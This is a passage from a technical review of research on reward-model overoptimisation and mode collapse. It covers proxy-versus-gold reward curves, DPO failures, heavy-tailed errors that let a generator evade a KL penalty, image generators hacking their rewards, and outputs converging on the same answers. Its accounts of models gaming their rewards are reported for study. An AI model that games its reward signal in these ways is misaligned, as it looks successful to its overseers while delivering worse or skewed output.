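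Larger proxies overoptimised less. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the gold reward substantially, but making four passes over the same data instead of one did not raise it. The size of the model being tuned made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter model started from a better position and gained less than a 1.2-billion one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.

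At a given KL, reinforcement learning optimised and overoptimised less than best-of-n, so KL doesn't measure optimisation on the same scale for both methods. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, the standard protection against this problem. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. A stronger penalty stopped the model earlier on the same curve, much as ending training early would. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

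Fresh feedback does change the curve, at least on paper. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and distances add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k$$

The extra term, $\beta d \ln k$, reduces the damage that $\beta$ represents. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute that damage to outputs leaving the range of the reward model's training data. New comparisons on the current outputs extend that range, but they don't reduce the losses from plain noise, which lower $\alpha$.

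In one printed example, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 picks "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picks a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picks a description of a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in, and its gold score is 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, but the experiments can't measure the harm from them because they treat the gold score as the truth. Gao and colleagues list this gap between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work.

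### Methods without a reward model

Direct preference methods such as DPO are also vulnerable to over-optimisation, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same preference pairs. They ran each method at seven penalty strengths and used GPT-4 to judge how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

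Win rates for all three methods rose and then fell as KL grew. With weak penalties, the models did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as Gao's reinforcement learning formula. The rise and fall in win rate is therefore better established than the exact formula.

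Rafailov and colleagues added a term that discourages long summaries, but the models still overoptimised. Training statistics were also of little use for detecting the problem. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at telling the preferred summary from the rejected one had almost no relation to its win rate.

The explanation is that DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each preference pair, so it leaves all other answers unconstrained. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. The data contain two conflicting judgements, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. Giving A and B 50% each minimises the loss, but so does giving them 1% each and C 98%, even though nobody has judged C. Rafailov and colleagues observed this effect in a small artificial environment, where the sequences in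 the preference data became less likely during training and some unseen ones took up a substantial share of the probability.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but didn't find a clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the best achievable gain in true reward scales roughly as

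$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

The argument treats tuning as picking the best from a set of independent normal draws. The best of $m$ draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward. Both resources limit $m$. A budget of $K$ nats allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ candidates. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, so the developer knows nothing about the quality of any others. If only a fraction $p$ of answers are relevant to a given prompt, the upper bound on the gain is

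$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves this bound to within a constant factor, even with noisy labels.

They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The datasets ranged from 600 comparisons to 300,000, and the largest had 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. To evaluate each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and used best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, to find the highest gold reward they could reach by selecting answers with that proxy.

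For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. It explained 97% to 99% in the other noiseless runs, and 95% to 96% when noise flipped about a third of the labels. Returns clearly diminish at a roughly logarithmic rate. The need for the square root is less certain, since plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0% in the first of these tests and fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. But $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted better in the noiseless runs with the two larger proxies.

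Under this law, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. A 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would raise the achievable gain by about 40% if the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$. A developer with a fixed dataset soon reaches a point where further tuning changes the outputs without improving them.

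The theory's ideal proxy assigns each answer its expected quality given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody has compared with anything gets the average score. Optimising against this proxy eventually stops improving quality but doesn't reduce it on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw must therefore come from real reward models giving unfamiliar outputs high scores, as the straight line did with long answers.

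Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and didn't train a generator. They checked the law using best-of-n and by reweighting the sampled answers with the exponential formula, an idealised version of reinforcement learning. The fit was almost the same for both, but the reweighting leaves out any effects of gradient training.

### When a few errors are enormous

A KL penalty works by making large changes to the generator expensive. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. This means that the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

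$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(\epsilon > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

A normal distribution is light-tailed, while a power law such as $P(\epsilon > x) = x^{-3}$ is heavy-tailed.

The proof builds a generator that cheats the penalty. Pick a high threshold $t$, and raise the total probability of all outputs that score above it to $10/t$. These outputs then contribute at least 10 to the average reward, however high the threshold. The cost in KL is roughly

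$$\frac{10}{t}\,\ln\frac{10/t}{P(r > t)}$$

With the power-law tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so its product with the factor $10/t$ goes to zero. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$, which cancels the shrinking factor and keeps the product from going to zero.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t after tuning | KL with tail $t^{-3}$ (nats) | KL with tail $e^{-t}$ (nats) |
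|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the bottom row, the power-law generator's extra reward comes from one output in 100,000, and the rest come out as they did before tuning. If the extreme scores are errors, true quality stays the same. The same method works for any target, not only 10. In the reweighting formula, the total $Z$ is infinite at every β, so no optimum exists.

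A dataset from this generator would look almost exactly like one from the reference model. The tuning would be wasted, and measuring drift would not reveal it. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will necessarily find this solution. With an ordinary KL penalty, they think reward and KL are more likely to grow together, in which case true quality might still improve. If the developer instead caps KL at a fixed value, they expect almost no gain in true quality.

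Best-of-n sampling has a similar weakness, even though ranking limits how much more common any one output can become. Kwa and colleagues prove this for a closely related procedure that keeps every output scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a heavy enough tail compared with that of quality, the average quality of the kept outputs returns to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. This happens because almost every output above a very high threshold is there because of a huge error, which is unrelated to its quality.

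When the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent, true quality grows without limit as β shrinks, provided that quality has no upper bound.

Real reward models seem to fall in the safe case. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of outputs would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03, so it was not a useful way to get around the penalty. The results for random token sequences were less clear, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

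If reward models have light tails, heavy tails can't explain why gold reward fell in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues point to dependence between error and quality, which the covariance formula also requires. In a footnote, they describe a reward that is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones, those within one standard deviation of average quality. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet if the noise is wide enough, nearly all the extreme scores belong to middling outputs, and strong selection can't raise average quality by more than one standard deviation.

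### Image generators tuned on a reward

Most current image generators are diffusion or flow-matching models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. Two methods introduced reward tuning to these models in 2023. DDPO treats each step as an action in reinforcement learning, and its rewards included a model's rating of how attractive the image is. DRaFT follows the gradient of the reward directly. The DRaFT paper already reported that tuned models sometimes lost variety and produced visual patterns specific to the reward, according to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026).

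Tuning an image generator can make it produce new images as well as change how often existing ones appear. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, point out that tuning alters the path from noise to image, so the path can end at images the original model would never produce. They prove that one training step is enough to cause this if it moves the endpoint in any direction that leads off the set of images the model could already make. The DPO loss for flow models pushes in such directions because it rewards the model for reconstructing the rejected image badly, and there are many ways to do that.

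How noticeable the drift is depends on the reward. A text-recognition reward scores only the lettering, so the rest of the image can get visibly worse. PickScore, a model of human preference, scores the whole image, and tuning on it usually produces images that still look good. Han and colleagues think drift can also occur with PickScore but be less noticeable.

*Flow-GRPO*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), adapts GRPO to flow models and gives the clearest before-and-after measurements. The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three separate rewards, with and without a KL penalty. The last two columns show scores that the training didn't target. DeQA rates image quality, and ImageReward predicts human preference. The untuned model scored 4.07 on DeQA and 0.87 on ImageReward.

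| Reward | KL penalty | Task score, before and after | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects, counts and positions | no | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Correct objects, counts and positions | yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Correctly written text | no | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Correctly written text | yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
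| PickScore | yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, training on the two narrow rewards badly damaged image quality. Training on PickScore didn't, but the images lost variety, converging on a single style and coming out nearly identical from different random starting points. The penalty prevented both problems and barely lowered the task score, though training took longer.

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping does not necessarily contradict Gao's result, because the two papers made different comparisons. Gao and colleagues compared true reward at equal KL, while Liu and colleagues compared image quality at equal task reward. The rewards also differ. A check on object counts is nearly accurate but measures nothing else about the image, so the penalty can preserve many qualities that the reward ignores. Gao's proxies were meant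 to measure overall quality and did so inaccurately, and keeping a generator close to the starting model doesn't reveal which of the remaining high scores are mistakes.

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tracked proxy and "gold" scores through similar training without a KL penalty. The gold score averages three models of image quality and preference, scaled so that the untuned generator scores 1. Tuning on object placement raised that task's score from 0.63 to 0.94 but lowered the gold score to 0.84. Tuning on written text raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.94 but lowered the gold score to 0.88. As the text training continued, lettering filled more of each picture, until the model produced correct text and little else. *GARDO* (2025) reports that the same text reward led to noisy images with blurry backgrounds.

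Some of this damage came from the training algorithm. GRPO limits each update by ignoring further gains once the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one exceeds a set threshold. Wang and colleagues found that this ratio averages below 1 in flow models, so the limit hardly ever restrains updates from well-rewarded samples. Correcting the ratio and balancing the updates across steps raised the gold score for text training from 0.88 to 0.99 at nearly the same accuracy, but the score for object placement rose only from 0.84 to 0.89. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no such correction can remove the errors in the reward itself.

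Tuning on PickScore raised Wang's gold score to 1.16, but the tuned model drew almost the same face from every random start, often on a distorted body. The gold score rates one picture at a time, so it can't detect that the pictures are all alike.

Reward models are also poor at detecting the flaws that tuning produces. Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro, an image generator, on several rewards. A human-preference reward called HPS led to oversaturated colours, while rewards for matching the prompt led to simple scenes built around a single object. Every reward led to malformed images, with duplicated limbs or a bear's head on a human body. The researchers then collected 202 pairs of images in which only one of the two had such flaws. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, and a widely used aesthetic score did so in 42%, worse than guessing. ImageReward did so in 68%, the most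 of any existing model tested.

However, tuning on HPS raised Janus-Pro's realism score from 0.36 to 0.45 on WISE, a benchmark that rates generated images. A weak generator can apparently become more realistic overall while also developing new defects.

Preference rewards can change who appears in the pictures as well as how the pictures look. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) describes using DRaFT to tune a generator of celebrity faces on PickScore. The original model's faces were more racially varied, and tuning commonly turned non-white faces into white ones. Nobody requested this change, and a student model trained on the images could not detect it.

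Measurements against real photographs are rarer than measurements against the untuned model. The usual tool is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It converts each image into a list of features and compares the means and covariances of those features across two sets of images, $p$ and $q$. With only one feature, of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the distance would be

$$(\mu_p - \mu_q)^2 + (\sigma_p - \sigma_q)^2$$

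*Generative diffusion models for agricultural AI* (2025) compares a generator's plant pictures with real images. Tuning the generator on experts' preferences raised its reward substantially, but it also raised its FID, for which a lower value means a closer match. The pictures the experts would like best were therefore collectively less like real plants. Part of that change may be welcome, since the tuned model also produced fewer bad images. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also treats lost variety and drift as common results of aggressive tuning, but it measures drift from the pretrained model, so its figures can't show whether the images moved towards real ones or away from them.

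Tuned image generators can degrade for reasons other than the reward. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) repeatedly trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own images, weighting them all equally so that there was no reward signal. The images still deteriorated. Small artefacts, some of them invisible to the eye, grew from one round to the next until they dominated training. The suspected cause is classifier-free guidance, a common technique for making images follow the prompt more closely. Researchers who find worse images after reward tuning therefore need a control run without the reward before they can attribute all of the decline to reward errors.

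## Why the range of outputs narrows

Tuned generators tend to give the same few answers, even when a request has hundreds of good ones. The objective is partly responsible, because it magnifies small differences in reward and doesn't even out the probabilities of answers that score the same. Preference data also contribute, because raters lean towards familiar text and a slight majority among them can become a near-certainty in the output. Researchers disagree about how much of this sameness was already present in pretrained models.

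### How concentrated the answers are

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) credits Robert Kirk and colleagues with showing in 2023 that tuning on human feedback helps models generalise but makes their outputs less varied. Parikh sent 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each and counted the exact words. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

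People's answers vary much more. Psychologists have recorded which example of a category people name first, and only 31% of people start with "oak". Across 20 categories that appear in both the census and those records, the most common answer makes up 69% of model answers and 36% of human ones, and model answers are more concentrated in 18 of the 20. The comparison isn't exact, because the people were listing as many examples as they could. They were also American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more.

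*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar their embeddings were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues mention synthetic data in the training sets as a possible reason why models from different companies give similar answers.

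The original study compared its pairs with answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same request easily exceed that, because they share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study do so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river.

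Asking for randomness doesn't help much. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls on prompts where every option should be equally likely. For some prompts, the gap between options exceeded 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one.

### What the objective does to equally good answers

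For the KL-penalised optimum, dividing one output's probability by another's cancels the total $Z$ and leaves

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that under common settings the target distribution has a single peak. "Mode collapse" means that a generator concentrates on one or a few kinds of output. If two outputs start equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, the better one ends up $e^{100}$ times as likely, a number with 44 digits.

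When the rewards are equal, the last term is zero, so equally good answers keep the same proportions relative to each other. Suppose a model answers a maths question with a standard proof 30% of the time, with an equally correct but unusual proof 2% of the time, and incorrectly otherwise. Once optimisation has removed the wrong answers, the standard proof makes up 94% of the answers and the unusual one 6%. Both shares have roughly tripled, and no choice of β will change the 15-to-1 ratio between them.

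Whether this counts as collapse depends partly on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as having several peaks only if every high-reward output is likely, and a split of 94 to 6 fails that test. But the imbalance came from the reference model, so variety among the right answers hasn't changed relative to that model.

If the rarer output has the higher reward, β determines which output is more likely after optimisation. In one of the paper's examples, the more common output has a reward of 0.75 and a starting log-probability of −4.05, while the rarer one has a reward of 1.0 and a starting log-probability of −5.95. They become equally likely at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. At β = 0.05, the rarer output is 22 times as likely as the other. A developer who wants both would have to choose β from a narrow range, which differs from one pair of outputs to the next.

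The KL-penalised optimum can make an output extremely rare without making it impossible. Juneja and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum, and they conclude that the generator cannot collapse onto a few outputs. The proof is correct, but it doesn't limit how rare an output can become. If two outputs start equally likely and one scores 0.1 lower, then at β = 0.005 the odds against the lower-scoring one are $e^{20}$, about 485 million to one. A dataset of a million samples would have roughly a 0.2% chance of containing it even once.

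Training can also widen the gap between equally good answers, as Geodesic's toy model showed. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rate for this kind of model:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here $a$ is an output's advantage. In the earlier example, two right answers start at 10% and 5%, and everything else counts as a single wrong answer. Solving the equation shows that the ratio between the two right answers grows from 2 to 1 at the start to about 7 to 1 when 90% of outputs are right and about 22 to 1 at 99%, so the generator loses a lot of variety while gaining the last few points of accuracy.

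The equation describes training on reward alone. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective to one whose optimum keeps the ratio at 2 to 1, so Sinha and colleagues go too far when they call the collapse inevitable whatever entropy bonus or KL penalty the developer adds. Still, the usual precautions can fail in practice. When Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, the model put most of its probability on one of them, despite an entropy bonus meant to keep it exploring.

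*When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026) argues that moderately concentrating a model's outputs on high-reward answers makes the model more reliable when users draw only a few samples, but that concentrating them further causes damage.

### How a small majority takes over

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and a reward model can learn the extent of that disagreement perfectly and still lead to one-sided output. Let $s$ be the share of raters who prefer A to B. In the standard preference model, the gap in reward between A and B is then $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. Putting this into the ratio formula gives

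$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this for both reinforcement learning and DPO in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1 they become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so A appears 98% of the time. The table assumes that A and B start out equally likely and are the only possible answers.

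| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the generator reproduces the raters' split, and an exactly even split stays even at any β. But real preferences are rarely exactly even, and neither are a reward model's estimates of them, so a slight preference for one of two synonyms can nearly eliminate the other. The exact figures also depend on the scale of the reward.

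Amplifying the majority can help when one answer really is better and some raters missed it, because it then works like a majority vote. Raters in the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used disagree 37% of the time, and much of that is probably random error. But the formula treats mistakes and differences in taste the same way, so it also removes variety that nobody objected to. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, a model that Slocum's team had tuned with DPO wrote twice about a Dr. Amelia looking after her father.

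Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether a developer can get the minority view back just by asking for it. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one. They trained models towards one side of each value and then asked them about new situations. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every question, even on topics left out of training. DPO and reinforcement learning moved them in the same direction.

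The models also got worse at giving the opposing answer when the prompt explicitly told them to. In most of these failures, the model also failed to recognise which answer expressed the requested view, and only a few were outright refusals. Weaker regularisation made the decline worse. The standard runs used unanimous preferences, so they don't show that a 60% majority would have the same effect. But they suggest that a developer who has tuned a generator strongly in one direction can't rely on prompts to fill the gaps in its data.

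### Raters favour familiar text

Even among equally good answers, people may prefer the more conventional one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and add it to the reward as a separate term:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln p(y)$$

A text's typicality is measured by the probability that a pretrained model gives it, and α is the strength of the bias.

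To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored correctness and helpfulness separately. The answer that was more predictable to a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score, with an α of 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in predictability to one above it raised an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness score by 17 to 19 percentage points.

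The pattern also appeared in four other preference datasets, where the preferred answer was the more predictable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. These results are weaker evidence about human taste because the pairs weren't matched on correctness, which most of these datasets don't score separately, and because GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of them. Even in HelpSteer, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A more predictable answer may be clearer, in which case part of α reflects something raters are right to reward.

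Putting the biased reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

When two answers are equally good, the bias raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, where it would otherwise stay the same as in the base model. This favours the answer that was already more likely under the base model. The effect matters most for requests like jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good. In the paper's illustration, five requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same pun about a coffee that got mugged.

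Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so their α has to be divided by the number of tokens. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057, and at β = 0.1 the exponent is only 1.06. Using 0.57 directly would overstate the exponent as 6.7, which would turn odds of 2 to 1 into about 100 to 1.

The bias is still strong enough to matter, because whole texts differ greatly in probability. In the Llama fit, a difference of one standard deviation in predictability per token gave the more typical answer odds of 1.42 to 1 of being preferred. Tuning at β = 0.1 would raise those odds to the tenth power, or about 33 to 1. In effect, typicality bias is another small majority, but it favours the more typical answer on every request. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026)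 adds that collecting more comparisons won't remove the bias, since even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would include it.

### Whether the sameness begins in pretraining

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models learn to be repetitive during pretraining, and that later training only reveals or magnifies this tendency. They began with two families of open models whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of tuning. They measured the average similarity of 50 answers to each of the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*.

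| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Answers were already very similar to one another after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. Largely the same requests drew the most uniform answers at that stage and later.

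This looks convincing for Olmo but weaker for Tülu. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same request that express different ideas. Tülu's answers after supervised fine-tuning are barely more similar than that, so on this measure DPO could account for most of the sameness. The comparison is rough because the benchmark came from other models, but it fits with a separate paper by Liu, described in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the stage with the largest drop in variety differs between model families, and that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they are meant to match.

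Parikh's results for one-word answers suggest that most of the narrowing happens by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The base model of Olmo 3.1 32B gave the answer most popular among the 105 models 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, then barely moved, ending at 57%. Some of that rise comes from the model learning to answer questions. To exclude this effect, Parikh compared the probabilities that base models assign to the half-dozen or so most popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance, and supervised fine-tuning didn't raise that share.

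Fortier and colleagues then tried to train new tendencies into a model. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on LIMA, a small set of instructions and answers, plus 30 examples of metaphors that avoided the topics and images under study. When they asked it for 100 metaphors on each of five topics, certain images were already clearly more common than others for four of the topics, such as a river for time and a shadow for doubt.

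Next they added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image accounted for 48% to 92% of the model's new metaphors. When it used the model's sixth choice, the share was only 1% to 12%. Implausible images, such as time as a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon, didn't catch on at all from one example, even after 14 passes through the data.

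The paper's results don't quite support its conclusion that supervised data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. When the researchers repeated the sandwich metaphor in the training set, five to seven copies, less than 1% of the examples, were enough to make the model use it. A better reading is that habits which go against pretraining need several times as much data to establish, and a large synthetic dataset that repeats such a habit could easily supply it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

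The most direct evidence for the pretraining view comes from prompting untuned base models. When the prompt only began a sentence about time, the completions varied widely, with images from rubber bands to worms. When the same prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant might, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of completions, while Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. Completions on topics such as nostalgia stayed more varied, with the most common image appearing in 16% to 31% of them.

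The choice of metaphor depends heavily on context. In a related test, the model used a river 82% of the time after seeing three well-worn metaphors, but only 27% of the time after seeing three less conventional ones, when it also produced 26 other images. Base models therefore seem able to produce both clichéd and varied text, and later training influences which users get. Training may also influence which cliché is most common, since Olmo's and Qwen's base models used the thief most often, while tuned models from several companies overwhelmingly use the river.

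Word frequency doesn't explain the favourites either. Picking answers in proportion to their frequency in large text collections would give the top answer in Parikh's categories an average share of 12%, but the actual average is 63%. If pretraining is the source of the favourites, it must work through something subtler than word frequency.

A reward can also affect a model that has had only supervised fine-tuning, because its training data may come from a model tuned on a reward. DeepSeek's six smaller models, for example, had only supervised training, on answers from a generator tuned by reinforcement learning. If such a model is repetitive, the generator's reward may be responsible. The cause can be hard to identify, as with the word "serendipity" in Olmo 3.1 32B. The base model never picked the word in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it did so 14% of the time. The word appears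 in just 395 of 2.15 million supervised examples, but in the tool-use part of the data, an artificial random-word tool returned it more often than any other word. Parikh treats this link as a correlation. DPO then cut the word's share to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%, so direct optimisation evidently didn't make the word popular in this model.

The planting experiments have a milder version of the same problem. Claude, itself a tuned model, wrote the added metaphors, and the researchers used a reward model's scores to choose which checkpoint to test. The choice of checkpoint probably made little difference, because the options were all late checkpoints of the same run. The tests on untuned base models avoid both issues, but those models had probably been trained on a good deal of text by tuned models. Fortier and colleagues suggest this for Qwen3, which needed less prompting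 than the others to become repetitive. A cleaner test would start from a model pretrained only on text from before chat assistants existed, and fine-tune it on answers written by people.

Supervised fine-tuning can also narrow outputs, even without a reward. People might answer the same prompt in many different ways. Dierking and colleagues note that if the training data includes only one answer per prompt, the training loss is lowest when the model gives that answer every time.

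Pretraining probably does a lot to determine which answers a model gives most often, but it doesn't determine how much more often the model gives them than other answers. In Parikh's census, two versions of DeepSeek's V3 with the same original pretraining differed widely. The March 2025 version gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2, which had further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, did so in only 7.

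## How the generated text differs from human writing

Text from tuned models differs from human writing in grammar, vocabulary, and the opinions and decisions it contains. It also scores higher than human writing on some reward models. Text from untuned base models is usually closer to human writing, though it has its own peculiarities. Most of the evidence compares a base model with a fully tuned one, so it shows the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and reward optimisation, and seldom the effect of the reward alone.

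### Reward scores as a detector

If tuning makes high-scoring text more common, a reward model should score tuned text higher than human writing. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) tested this in *ReMoDetect* by scoring human and GPT-4 stories with an open reward model of 435 million parameters that had not been trained for detection. The scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of 92.8%, meaning that a random GPT-4 story outscored a random human one about 93% of the time.

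Fairly mild selection can produce a gap that large. If there are no ties, a fresh output scores higher than the best of n others with probability 1/(n+1), so the AUROC between best-of-n outputs and unselected ones is n/(n+1). With n = 13, the AUROC is 92.9% and the KL divergence is only 1.6 nats. If GPT-4's stories scored about as well as human ones before tuning, a modest amount of optimisation against a similar reward would explain the result.

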